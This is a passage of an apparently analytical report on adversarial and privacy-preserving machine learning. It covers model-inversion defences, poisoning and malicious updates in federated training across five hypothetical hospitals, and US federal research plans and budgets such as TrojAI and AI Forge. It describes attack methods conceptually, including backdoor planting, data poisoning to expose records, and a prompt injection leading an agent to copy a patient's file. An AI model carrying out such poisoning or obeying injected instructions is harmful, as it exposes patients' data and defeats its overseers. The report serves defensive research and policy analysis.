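- They deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training image. The attack still succeeded for 59.2% of the reconstructions, compared with 63.4% for an undefended model of similar accuracy that had trained on whole images.
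- They shuffled the names on the photographs, so the network could fit its training set only by memorising it. The attack then failed to reconstruct recognisable people.

The experiment with shuffled names is the weakest evidence. When one name covers photographs of many different people, the attack has no typical face to find, however much the network has memorised. Membership inference might still work very well on such a model. The other two experiments are stronger evidence that model inversion doesn't depend on memorised images, but the paper's title makes a broader claim about privacy.

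Torp and colleagues tested causation by reversing adversarial training. Their method adds a faint pattern to a photograph that makes the model misidentify the person as someone else, then trains the model to output that second person's name. This rewards the model for using the faint patterns. They trained ten networks on FaceScrub and used the reversed training on a randomly chosen half. Average leakage fell from 84% to 6.5% with the reversed training.

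That is good evidence that the reversed training reduces this kind of leakage, at least for one network design and one dataset. MID, BiDO and TL-DMI may work in the same way, but the evidence for them is only a correlation. Some privacy defences may not make a model easier to fool. Torp and colleagues found no such trade-off for four other defences, which obstruct the gradients that the attack follows.

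### Repeating the test with stronger attacks

Three months later, the same three researchers reported in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) that these exceptions were partly illusory. They gave the attack a different loss function and a step size ten times as large, then used it on nine defences, an undefended model, two strengths of adversarial training, and MixUp, which trains on blends of two images. They also judged the original attack's reconstructions with a second classifier, which was adversarially trained.

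The table shows leakage for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. Some of the models differ from those in the July study, so their starting figures differ too.

| Training | Standard attack | Strongest attack tried | Standard attack, robust classifier as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
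| Reversed adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Adversarial training (stronger version) | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |

NegLS had looked like one of the best defences because it hampered one attack, but a simple change to that attack restored most of the leakage. The language-model defences failed against adaptive attacks in the same way. Only the reversed training remained effective on FaceScrub, but Smith and colleagues consider it an experimental tool because it deliberately sacrifices robustness.

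The last row is harder to interpret because the result depends on the judge. Adversarial training reduced leakage from 82.3% to 43.0% when measured with the standard judge, which suggests that it helps privacy, but nearly doubled leakage, from 46.3% to 90.1%, when measured with the robust judge. Smith and colleagues argue that the standard judge fails to detect visible facial structure. But a robust judge may be biased towards faces from a robust model because the two rely on similar features, and the paper does not treat either judge as ground truth. Asking people to identify the faces would be a better test.

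They then fitted the July regression to the original three defences and undefended models, and used it to predict leakage for the rest, leaving out the reversed training. The measure of fit, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was 0.598 with the standard attack and judge, and 0.740 with the stronger attacks and the robust judge. The paper also reports a fit of 0.317 using the coefficients published in July, but it is fairer to compare 0.740 with 0.598. The result makes the trade-off look more general, though it is still a correlation and part of the improvement depends on the disputed judge.

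The nine defences do not include differential privacy, and the experiments cover only image classifiers. The conflict matters less for the hospitals' scan model, because each answer represents a diagnosis rather than a person. Membership inference is the greater worry if the hospitals use adversarial training.

### A malicious update behind the masks

The masks used in secure aggregation also hide malicious updates. Suppose the server averages updates from five hospitals, and each honest update has a length of about 1. A dishonest hospital that sends an update of length 500 can move the average by about 100. If the server had access to the individual updates, it could discard the outlier or take a median instead. Because it can recover only the sum, it may detect that something is wrong but can't identify which hospital is responsible.

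A norm bound is a limit on the length of each update. With a limit of 1, the dishonest hospital can move the average by at most 0.2 in each round. It can prove that it has kept to the limit through a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement about hidden numbers is true without revealing anything else about them. In outline:

1. The hospital sends a commitment to every number in its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that it hides the number but stops the hospital from changing it later.
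2. To prove that a number lies between 0 and 15, the hospital commits to four binary digits, then proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the number. The number 16 would need a fifth digit.
3. The hospital proves in a similar way that the squares of all its numbers add up to no more than the square of the limit.
4. The server combines the commitments from all the hospitals and checks them against the sum of the updates. This stops a hospital from proving one update and sending another.

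Such checks take more computation when a model has more weights. *ACORN* (Bell et al., 2023) reported that they added about a tenth to the traffic of secure aggregation, and that a participant could process 250,000 numbers of 16 bits each in under 80 seconds. If the time grew in proportion, a model with 25 million weights would take each hospital about two hours per round. Hospitals with good servers could tolerate that for a short training run, or reduce it by updating only a small part of the model.

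The proof establishes that an update is small, but a dishonest hospital can stay within the limit and still move the model by up to 10 over 50 rounds, in a direction of its choice. It can also train on mislabelled scans and still produce updates of normal size. Hidde Lycklama and colleagues found in *RoFL* (2023) that norm bounds stop some severe attacks, but argued that a complete defence is difficult. Models have to learn from rare cases, and a backdoor for a rare input can look much like such a case.

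### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

A dishonest hospital may also poison the data to learn about other hospitals' patients. In 2022, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker who tampered with less than 0.1% of a training set could make inference attacks on other people's records 10 to 100 times as effective.

Suppose the dishonest hospital has a copy of a patient's scan, which shows a tumour, and wants to know whether another hospital used it for training. It adds several copies of the scan, labelled "no tumour", to the training data. If the other hospital did not use the scan, the model learns the false label and might give a tumour probability of 0.02. If it did, the correct label partly offsets the false ones, and the probability might be 0.30. Without the poisoned copies, the model would have recognised the tumour either way, perhaps with probabilities of 0.90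 and 0.93, and the smaller difference would have made it much harder for the attacker to tell whether the scan was used.

Cryptography does not prevent this attack. Multiparty computation would hide each hospital's scans but still train the model on poisoned ones, because each hospital can choose its own input. Tramèr and colleagues therefore question how much privacy such protocols give when participants can supply any data they like.

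Differential privacy limits how much an attacker can learn by poisoning the training data. The definition covers every possible dataset, including a poisoned one, so the limit set by ε still holds. But an ε of 8 permits a lot of leakage, and poisoning may bring an attacker closer to that limit. A developer who accepts a large ε because ordinary attacks fall well short of the worst case should also test with attacks that poison the data.

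### Which guarantees survive for the five hospitals

The hospitals could train the model with secure aggregation, norm bounds and differential privacy for each patient, then use randomised smoothing to answer clinics' queries. The table shows what they could still guarantee.

| Protection | Does it survive? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The server cannot see any one hospital's update | Yes | The server must follow the protocol and not collude with the other four hospitals |
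| The limit ε for each patient | Yes, even if another hospital poisons its data | The patient's own hospital must clip gradients correctly, and the honest hospitals must add enough noise |
| The certified radius for a prediction | Yes, but probably for fewer scans | It depends on how well the private model classifies noisy copies |
| Group privacy as a limit on a dishonest hospital | No | The hospital can poison hundreds of scans, or send an update that comes from no scans at all |
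| Discarding suspicious updates or taking a median | No | The server sees only the sum |

The privacy guarantee for patients and the robustness guarantee for predictions are compatible because they apply at different times. Smoothing is applied to the finished model without using the training scans again, so it uses none of the privacy budget. The smoothing proof holds for any model, however the hospitals trained it. However, the noise added during training and the noise added at prediction both reduce accuracy.

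If the server added the noise for private training after seeing the exact sum, the hospitals would have to trust the server. They can instead each add a fifth of the required variance before masking their updates. But a dishonest hospital can leave out its share or later subtract it from the published result. Either way, the remaining noise has a standard deviation about 11% below the planned level, so the true ε is larger than the hospitals think. If each adds a quarter of the variance, the four honest hospitals provide enough noise on their own.

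The hospitals could limit poisoning by making a whole hospital the unit of privacy. At ε = 1, a dishonest hospital could then raise the probability of a particular misreading from 0.1% to at most 0.27%, however many scans it poisoned. But enough noise to hide one hospital's contribution out of five would probably drown out what the model learned from the other four. This approach suits a company training across millions of phones much better.

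They could also use adversarial training inside private training. The privacy proof would still hold, because the program can alter each scan using only that scan and the current weights, then clip the gradient as usual. But the results may be poor. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found that adversarial changes and gradient clipping together make a model generalise badly.

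### When the conflicts can be avoided

Sharma and colleagues built a system for testing defences in combination. They started with 35 published defences, but many had no public code or no longer ran, and only 11 went into the final tests. They tested more than 700 combinations of these on a small network and CIFAR-10, and counted a conflict when a combination reduced accuracy or weakened one of the defences by more than a set threshold.

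Private training conflicted with a robustness defence that modified the finished model, and adversarial training conflicted with a privacy defence applied at deployment. Removing unusual records before private training caused no conflict, and removing them before adversarial training improved both defences. These results suggest that the hospitals are more likely to avoid conflicts by combining defences that act on different things, such as the data and the training process, than by combining two that both change the model's decisions.

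The order of the steps can also matter. Sharma and colleagues removed unusual records and inserted a watermark before training, and the watermark's strength changed when they swapped the two steps. A filter may mistake watermarked examples for bad data, so filtering first is probably safer.

A combination can also pass these tests and still invalidate the privacy proof. Suppose the hospitals remove the scans that look least like the others, then train with an ε of 1. Adding one patient's scan could change which other scans the filter removes, so her influence extends beyond one clipped gradient and the stated ε no longer covers the whole process. Sharma and colleagues measured privacy through membership inference, which might not detect this problem. The hospitals can avoid it with a fixed rule that judges each scan on its own, such as rejecting any scan with impossible brightness values.

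Predicting conflicts between defences without experiments has proved unreliable. One earlier method predicted that adversarial training and backdoor removal would work together, but its inventors found in tests that they interfered. Sharma and colleagues also contradicted several published claims of compatibility, possibly because they used different versions of the defences. The hospitals would therefore have to attack the complete system they intend to sell, using inputs designed for its combination of defences, and repeat the privacy audit whenever they change any part of the training.

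## What federal research plans ask for and what has been funded

The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 requires the US government to write a plan for the cybersecurity research it funds and update the plan every four years. The December 2023 plan covers several of the five hospitals' problems, including poisoned training data, leaks from a finished model, and joint training across institutions. Newer federal plans for AI security focus on attacks that change what a system does and contain much less on the privacy of training data.

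### Who decides and who pays

The Act assigns the plan to the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, and to its computing research programme, NITRD. Officials from about a dozen agencies drafted the 2023 plan after inviting comments from industry, universities and the public. The drafters included staff from NIST, the National Security Agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and DARPA, the military's agency for high-risk research.

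The National Science and Technology Council's *Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2023) does not allocate money. Each agency decides how to fit the plan's priorities into its own programmes. Science agencies such as NSF fund research across many disciplines. Mission agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security mostly fund applied work they expect to use in the near or medium term. NITRD coordinates only unclassified research, and a separate subcommittee handles classified work, so the public documents don't show everything the government funds.

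Two regular publications show how agencies respond to the plan. A roadmap matches agency programmes to the plan's priorities, and a supplement to the president's budget reports how much agencies spent and how much they are requesting.

### From the 2019 plan to the 2023 plan

Adversarial and privacy-preserving machine learning were on the federal agenda before large language models became widely used. In June 2019, two subcommittees of the National Science and Technology Council held a workshop on AI and security. The Council's summary of the workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020), lists research needs including secure training, defences against adversarial inputs, and ways to verify a model's robustness and privacy.

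The National Science and Technology Council's *Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategic Plan* (December 2019) made AI and privacy two of its six priority areas. It warned that security, safety and privacy "can be in tension", and aimed to avoid "endless attack-defense cycles" by simulating the strategies of attackers and defenders in advance.

The 2023 plan replaced the six areas with three broader ones: protecting people, establishing trust, and making systems resilient. It also added three applications of special importance, including secure and trustworthy AI. The table compares the two plans on the subjects of the earlier sections.

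| Subject | 2019 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on models | Tools for understanding attacks and defences, including poisoning, backdoors, altered inputs and inference attacks | Adversarial machine learning research on manipulated training data, exploited weaknesses, and leaks about the data or the model |
| Proofs of security | Formal methods to verify robustness during training and use | Formal methods that work on today's large models, and theory on the limits of robustness |
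| Leaks of training data | Cryptography for sharing data without revealing its sources; ways to correct unauthorised personal information used by models | Techniques to prevent data leakage and the reconstruction of training data |
| Joint computation | Privacy controls for distributed analysis, such as multiparty computation | Secure, privacy-preserving federated learning across institutions |
| Privacy in general | One of six priority areas | One research objective under trust; privacy as an attribute of AI left mainly to another plan |

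The 2023 plan describes defences as "brittle" and attributes this to a focus on individual attack methods, weak testing, and an inability to understand human alignment. The first two reasons fit the evidence from adaptive attacks. The plan also asks for theory on the fundamental limits of robustness. Such a theory could show whether the accuracy the hospitals lose through adversarial training is unavoidable or a weakness of current methods.

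The request for research on federated learning closely matches the hospitals' situation. It covers end-to-end security and "verifiably secure composability", which means proving that parts that are secure on their own remain secure when combined. The hospitals would need such a proof to know whether their patients' ε still holds when one hospital leaves out its share of the noise.

The cybersecurity plan covers only part of the research on privacy. NIST lists security and privacy among its seven attributes of trustworthy AI. The Council pointed to the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, updated in May 2023, for work on privacy, fairness, accountability and explainability, and focused its own section on AI that is safe, secure and resilient. But it kept data leakage in the cybersecurity plan, since an attacker who extracts a patient's letter from a model violates both privacy and security. None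 of the research actions for AI mentions differential privacy by name. Because privacy is split between the two plans, a later administration could drop much of the privacy agenda by rewriting the AI plan without changing the cybersecurity plan.

### What the agencies listed

The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 Federal Cybersecurity R&D Strategic Plan Implementation Roadmap* (2024) marks about two dozen programmes as contributing to secure and trustworthy AI. It gives their names but not their budgets or results. Several names, such as Homeland Security's "Cyber Machine Learning", suggest that the programmes use AI to defend ordinary networks rather than protecting AI itself.

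The labels are also too broad to show where the money goes. NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace programme, which had more than 1,000 active grants, is marked under 11 of the roadmap's 12 headings. Its newer Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice programme is marked under nine. Someone could count both programmes as funding for secure AI, or for supply-chain security, without knowing how many grants concern either topic.

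The roadmap lists 11 DARPA programmes, none of them under secure and trustworthy AI. The Council warns that the list is incomplete, and DARPA had announced GARD, a large programme on adversarial attacks, in 2019.

### Programmes on attacks and backdoors

GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, aimed to develop defences that would work against broad classes of attack instead of one attack at a time. Its researchers released a public testbed called Armory and a dataset called APRICOT, which contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. The patches are designed to make a model report an object that isn't there. They are a more realistic test than tiny changes to pixels, because an attacker can stick a patch on a wall without editing the image file.

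These tools are useful for testing but are not a general defence. The Council still called defences brittle in December 2023, more than four years after DARPA announced GARD. DARPA's later programme, SABER, focuses more on finding failures in particular systems. It is building a team to attack AI-enabled military equipment, such as autonomous vehicles, under realistic conditions.

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, started two programmes in 2019. TrojAI dealt with backdoors, and SAILS dealt with attacks on privacy, including membership inference and the reconstruction of training data.

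TrojAI worked as a series of competitions. NIST supplied trained models, some with backdoors and some without, and research teams wrote programs to estimate the probability that a given model had a backdoor. NIST then ran the programs on models the teams had not seen and published the scores. The competitions began with image classifiers and later included language models. The detectors mainly used the two approaches described earlier, trigger reconstruction and weight inspection.

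This is a fairer test than having researchers look for backdoors they planted themselves, because the teams did not know the triggers. But the organisers trained the models before receiving the detectors, so the scores do not cover adaptive attacks like the one Khilar tried.

### The US-UK prize challenges

The US and UK governments tested privacy methods through a joint competition in 2022 and 2023, with about $1.6 million in prizes. NIST and NSF ran the American side. One task was to detect suspicious payments using data held by a payment network and several banks, and the other was to predict who would catch an infectious disease from records split among several organisations. Both tasks used synthetic data.

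Teams first described their designs and then built working systems. Independent red teams attacked the finalists' systems, which made the competition unusually informative because it tested working programs as well as designs. The competition also led to the blog series on federated learning that NIST wrote with the UK government.

Because the teams used synthetic data, their results do not show how well the designs would work in real hospitals. A team that protects a simulated population does not have to deal with duplicate patients, inconsistent records, or a hospital that drops out halfway through training. Hospitals could use a winning design, but they would have to repeat the accuracy tests and the attacks on their own data.

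### The budget for cybersecurity and privacy

No published budget shows how much the government spends on either adversarial or privacy-preserving machine learning. The closest category, "Cyber Security and Privacy" in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), also covers much research unrelated to AI.

| Agency | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested | Change, 2025 to 2026 |
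|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 185.4 | 261.9 | 195.6 | −25% |
| Other defence research | 203.7 | 168.5 | 107.3 | −36% |
| NSF | 121.1 | 109.9 | 32.2 | −71% |
| NIST | 92.8 | 84.0 | 82.4 | −2% |
| Department of Energy | 78.8 | 78.1 | 38.0 | −51% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 24.4 | 35.7 | 37.0 | +4% |
| ARPA-H (health research) | 26.3 | 81.3 | 0 | −100% |
| Transportation and National Institutes of Health | 13.3 | 14.4 | 10.3 | −28% |
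| **Total** | **745.9** | **833.8** | **502.9** | **−40%** |

For 2026, the administration asked for a 40% cut in cybersecurity and privacy funding overall and a 71% cut at NSF. It asked for a smaller cut of 25% in NSF's main AI category, from $549.4 million to $412.0 million. Defence agencies, including DARPA, accounted for 52% of the cybersecurity and privacy total in 2025 and would have accounted for 60% under the 2026 request. This would have left a smaller share for open-ended university research and a larger share for military needs.

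These cuts are only requested, and Congress decides what agencies can spend. Although the Council published the supplement in May 2026, the figures come from the budget sent to Congress a year earlier, and the supplement warns that they may differ from final spending. It also notes that agencies tend to spend more than they request in high-priority areas, because they receive and fund more proposals. If so, comparing an estimate with a request exaggerates the fall, though this extra spending is unlikely to explain a cut of 71%.

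Another table in the supplement shows how much of the cybersecurity and privacy money the agencies also count as AI research. The amount was $151.1 million in 2024 and $199.9 million in 2025, and the agencies requested $65.6 million for 2026. ARPA-H supplied about a third of the 2025 amount and requested nothing for 2026. These figures are closer to the subject but still a poor measure of spending on it, because they can include AI that detects network intruders and because DARPA reports nothing in that table.

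Relevant work also appears in other categories. The AI category includes work to reduce weaknesses from "data exposure, model manipulation, or other adversarial attacks", and the category for managing large datasets includes differential privacy. IARPA is listed as a participating agency but has no line in the budget tables, so the tables do not separately show what it spent on TrojAI or SAILS.

### AI Forge

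In July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which proposed a DARPA-led programme on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA and NSF announced the resulting programme, AI Forge, in June 2026. They are working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that works with AI companies.

DARPA's *AI Forge* sets out 15 research challenges, five on each of the three topics. The challenges draw on a January 2026 workshop attended by eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA chose problems that matter for national security but lack an immediate commercial payoff, because companies have less reason to work on them.

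The interpretability challenges involve explaining what a system does, from the causes of a single decision to failures that develop over many steps. The control challenges include recording where a system's components came from, confining agents to a restricted environment, and correcting agents while they run. The five adversarial robustness challenges are the most closely related to the attacks discussed in earlier sections.

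| Challenge | What DARPA wants |
|---|---|
| Compromised training data | Models that resist poisoning and backdoors even when nobody can find the bad data |
| Adaptive attackers | Defences that detect repeated probing and respond to it, including attacks run by other AI systems |
| Groups of agents | Ways for agents to keep cooperating safely when an attacker controls some of them |
| Continual learning | Systems that learn from new data while resisting slow poisoning, and can remove its effects without full retraining |
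| Measurement | Shared benchmarks that test performance under adaptive attack and are credible enough for deployment decisions |

In the first challenge, DARPA warns that a "trivially small, constant number of manipulated files" can plant a backdoor, the pattern Souly and colleagues recently found with 250 poisoned documents. It wants methods that "verifiably bound the influence" of suspect data. Partitioning defences and differential privacy already do this, but a practical bound on how much 250 poisoned documents can influence a large language model would be a major advance.

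The challenge on continual learning starts from DARPA's more debatable position that military systems need to adapt too quickly to wait for retraining. DARPA accepts that learning from live data creates serious weaknesses. The hospitals could instead check new scans before each round of training, because tumours don't change their appearance from one day to the next to evade scanners.

### Whether AI Forge covers privacy

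None of the 15 challenges has privacy as its main subject. The document's introduction mentions "individual and organizational privacy boundaries" among the needs of national security, but no challenge develops the point. The document does not mention differential privacy, membership inference, training-data extraction or secure computation.

The nearest match is the control challenge on restricted environments for agents. DARPA wants these environments to stop an agent from leaking sensitive data or moving it between classification levels. They would help if the hospitals' report-writing system could open several patients' files and a prompt injection caused it to try to copy one patient's file into another's. They would not protect a letter that the system's model had memorised during training, because the letter would already be inside the model when the agent started work.

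The challenges also omit model extraction, although three US agencies described large-scale copying of American models as a serious threat a few months later. The AI Action Plan had specified the three topics, which explains the omissions. DARPA intends to revise the challenges every six months, so the missing topics could be added later.

AI Forge is too new to have produced results. NSF said that a nonprofit would run a forum of universities, companies and government agencies from summer 2026, and that the forum would fund fast-paced university projects. NSF also promised researchers access to the companies' models and computing power, which most universities could not afford. DARPA reports nearly 130 responses to its first call for interested researchers, which shows that universities are interested but not whether anyone has a promising solution. Its programme page gives no budget.

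### The August 2026 strategy

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) covers a wide range of technologies, from nuclear energy to space. It is the first White House document with that title since 1995, according to *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026). The threats it lists include attempts to steal American intellectual property and sensitive data.

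The White House technology strategy lists AI among 14 critical technology areas, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers federal technology. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* counts 15 areas, with 12 subfields under AI. MeriTalk reports that the AI priorities include foundation models, groups of agents, robotics and AI security. The cybersecurity priorities include digital identity and encryption that could withstand a quantum computer. MeriTalk mentions no separate priority for privacy in either area.

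In an appendix, the White House tells relevant agencies to include in their research a "dedicated focus" on American leadership in the listed areas. Agencies could easily justify funding adversarial machine learning under "AI security". Privacy-preserving methods could also qualify, because the listed subfields are only examples, but a programme manager would have to explain why they belong.

The strategy also tells agencies to put money where it adds to private investment instead of competing with it. It leaves the details for AI and the other technologies to later plans, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Security Council will coordinate. MeriTalk notes that these plans have no deadline.

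### What remains of the 2023 privacy commitments

The most specific privacy commitments came from President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. It required NIST to write guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, and NSF to fund a network of privacy researchers and apply lessons from the US-UK prize challenges. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

NIST still published the final version of its differential privacy guidelines, SP 800-226, two months after the order was revoked. The guidelines remain available for voluntary use, but the order no longer requires NIST to develop them further.

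An Act of Congress, which a president cannot revoke, requires the federal government to plan cybersecurity research. But the Act does not fix the plan's content, and the AI section of the 2023 plan is based partly on the revoked order. The section's research actions on data leakage and federated learning were always guidance to agencies rather than promises to fund particular projects.

Privacy also remains an official research area. In the May 2026 supplement, the Council describes research on identifying privacy violations, building privacy controls into systems, and keeping the use of data consistent with constitutional rights. The supplement emphasizes surveillance and the suppression of personal and religious freedom more than the 2019 plan did. A project on membership inference could still fit the description, but the 2026 request included much less money for the category as a whole.

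### Plans still to come

The administration has been rewriting the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, and the future of the privacy work that the Council left to that plan depends on the new version. OSTP asked for public comments on a new version in April 2025. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that an AI plan from OSTP was still due. This may be one of the detailed plans promised in the August strategy, which could be separate from the Strategic Plan.

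NSF asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science from outside the executive branch, to identify research priorities for securing AI. The agenda in the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists sessions on threat models, AI agents, testing, and adapting older security methods at a two-day meeting in April. No session was devoted to privacy, but speakers may have discussed it, and one panellist, Bo Li, studies both robustness and privacy.

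The meeting is meant to lead to an issue paper on research priorities and gaps. The paper was still forthcoming on 11 May 2026 (D'Amico, 2026, *Securing AI Systems*). It could influence NSF funding before the next federal cybersecurity research plan does, since that plan is due in December 2027.

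## The argument for making both a federal research priority

The case for giving both fields federal priority has five premises:

1. Government and critical services rely on learned models.
2. Those models have weaknesses that ordinary cybersecurity does not remove.
3. Data that could serve the public is often sensitive, and divided among organisations that can't pool it.
4. Companies underinvest in the science that all of them would share.
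5. Publicly funded research can improve matters.

All five could be true and the case could still fail, if the money would do more good elsewhere.

### Reliance on learned models

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, warns that attacks on AI in military systems and critical infrastructure could undermine strategic stability, and that the consequences are likely to grow as governments rely more on AI for decisions. *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document* (McDaniel, Holz and colleagues, 2021) sets out a research agenda from a workshop that NSF held with its German counterpart. It lists malware detection, robotics and avionics among the critical uses of learned models.

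Both documents describe a trend, but neither measures how much would stop working if a model failed. That depends on how people use the model's answers. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), David Martinez of MIT Lincoln Laboratory proposed leaving a task to a machine when confidence in it is high and mistakes do little harm, as in spam filtering, and having a person decide when confidence is low and mistakes do serious harm. A hospital whose radiologists read every scan anyway could manage without the model for a week, but a clinic with no radiologist could not. The premise is plausible, but how strongly it supports the argument depends on how many public services resemble the clinic.

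### Weaknesses that ordinary security leaves in place

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report from a July 2022 workshop of company security staff, academics, lawyers and officials, explains why flaws in models can be harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software, which a company can often fix by changing a few lines of code. Fixing a model may require retraining, which can be expensive and lower accuracy on honest inputs, and sometimes no fix exists. A fix for one version may not work on another that a customer has fine-tuned. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw, since someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may or may not be attacking it. Musser and colleagues therefore expect organisations to keep using flawed models and try to limit the damage.

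A NIST workshop with more than 400 participants found that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. Disconnecting one machine may not stop a compromised agent that has access to several services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same system can give different outputs under similar conditions.

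This is good support for the premise as worded, but it doesn't make ordinary security less useful. Most participants in the 2022 workshop thought that existing procedures for tracking and disclosing flaws could be extended to cover AI. Fatima's *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers from the R Street Institute, still ranks the traditional tools as paramount. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes a face-recognition company whose badly configured web service let anyone download its code and training data. An attacker could have used these to prepare white-box attacks, and configuring the service correctly would have prevented that.

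### Sensitive data in separate hands

The National Science and Technology Council advanced this premise in its 2023 plan by asking for federated learning across institutions, and the US and British governments did so by building prize challenges around payment and health records. Musser and colleagues describe overlapping federal and state security rules for health and financial information, among other categories, which support the claim that such data is sensitive. McDaniel and colleagues write that carefully curated datasets are likely to be small in many fields, which is a reason to combine them.

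There is less evidence about the benefit. The prize challenges used synthetic records, so they could provide no evidence of what the public loses when real records are kept separate. The five hospitals could get direct evidence by comparing a model trained at one hospital with one trained across all five. If the joint model detected hardly any more tumours, the elaborate cryptography would not be worthwhile.

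The premise also assumes that data is both sensitive and divided among holders, but these conditions don't always occur together. A census office holds all of its sensitive data itself, so it needs output privacy but doesn't need a protocol among rival holders. Sensitivity alone is enough to justify work on differential privacy, but work on federated learning and secure computation for joint training is justified only by the division of data among holders.

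### Whether companies underinvest

Musser and colleagues write that industry "may underinvest" in security and that this creates an opening for public research. McDaniel and colleagues say that users of machine learning lack incentives to pay for robust and verifiable models.

The survey evidence is weaker than it first appears. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies, of which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. The two figures probably come from the same small survey, since 25 out of 28 is 89%. The survey also measured how well organisations protected their own models, which is weak evidence of how much they contribute to science that everyone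 can use.

Companies have contributed considerably to this research. Anthropic helped run and publish the 250-document poisoning study, and Google released both VaultGemma and a free library for private training. But companies have much less reason to publish evidence against their own products. According to Musser and colleagues, several workshop participants felt that flaws in AI attract unusual attention, which discourages disclosure, and organisations may prefer not to look for them at all. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one flaw in a machine-learning model listed in the US National Vulnerability Database. It let an attacker copy Proofpoint's spam filter by studying its outputs, then use the copy to get messages past the original.

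The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) calculates that philanthropies spend roughly one dollar on AI safety and security research for every 400 dollars invested in AI capabilities. This ratio leaves out what companies and governments spend on the same research, so it can't show that industry underinvests. The premise that industry underinvests is strongest for independent testing and shared tools, and weakest for research on new attacks, which companies already publish a lot of.

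### What public research can change

A participant in the 2022 workshop said that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while "adding defenses can take hundreds". Musser and colleagues therefore recommend public money for open-source security tools. They also recommend government test beds, modelled on a voluntary federal test that lets developers check face-recognition systems for bias. McDaniel and colleagues ask for research on formal verification, which means proving that a model has a stated property. In 2021 the best methods could handle only small models, while several companies already had models with billions of parameters.

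Differential privacy is the best example of research that led to practical use. Raff and colleagues list the US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft among its users since its introduction in 2006. This history shows that good theory can spread, but not that a federal priority would produce more of it. DARPA's GARD programme on robustness produced public tools but no general defence.

Targeted funding may also change research less than its backers hope. The Paris Peace Forum cites a 2026 study which found that thematic programmes shift the direction of research only gradually, and by about as much as untargeted funding does. There is fair evidence that public money can produce tools, tests and theory. It is unknown whether it can produce a general defence against attacks, because nobody has shown that a lack of money has prevented one.

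### Real attackers use simpler means

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not made these defences a priority. The paper's search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

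Apruzzese and colleagues obtained records from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was so uncertain about about 9,000 phishing pages that a human expert was needed. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks. The researchers also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

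Later papers have not overturned this finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, published in May 2026, repeats the point for systems that detect network intrusions. But an attacker can mislead a model without computing a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes to a malicious file and keep whichever works best. The companies that US agencies accused of copying American models in 2026 allegedly did so by sending ordinary questions through fraudulent accounts, and prompt injection needs only well-chosen words. All of these attacks belong to adversarial machine learning, so the objection, though strong against a programme devoted to tiny pixel changes, is much weaker against the field as a whole.

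Counts of incidents are also unreliable. Musser and colleagues believe that public lists badly undercount attacks, because victims have reasons to keep quiet and many security teams lack the expertise to recognise an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients. A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety and no evidence of danger, so advocates of a federal priority have to show harm in some other way. Model copying is currently their best example, because several companies and three federal agencies have described it.

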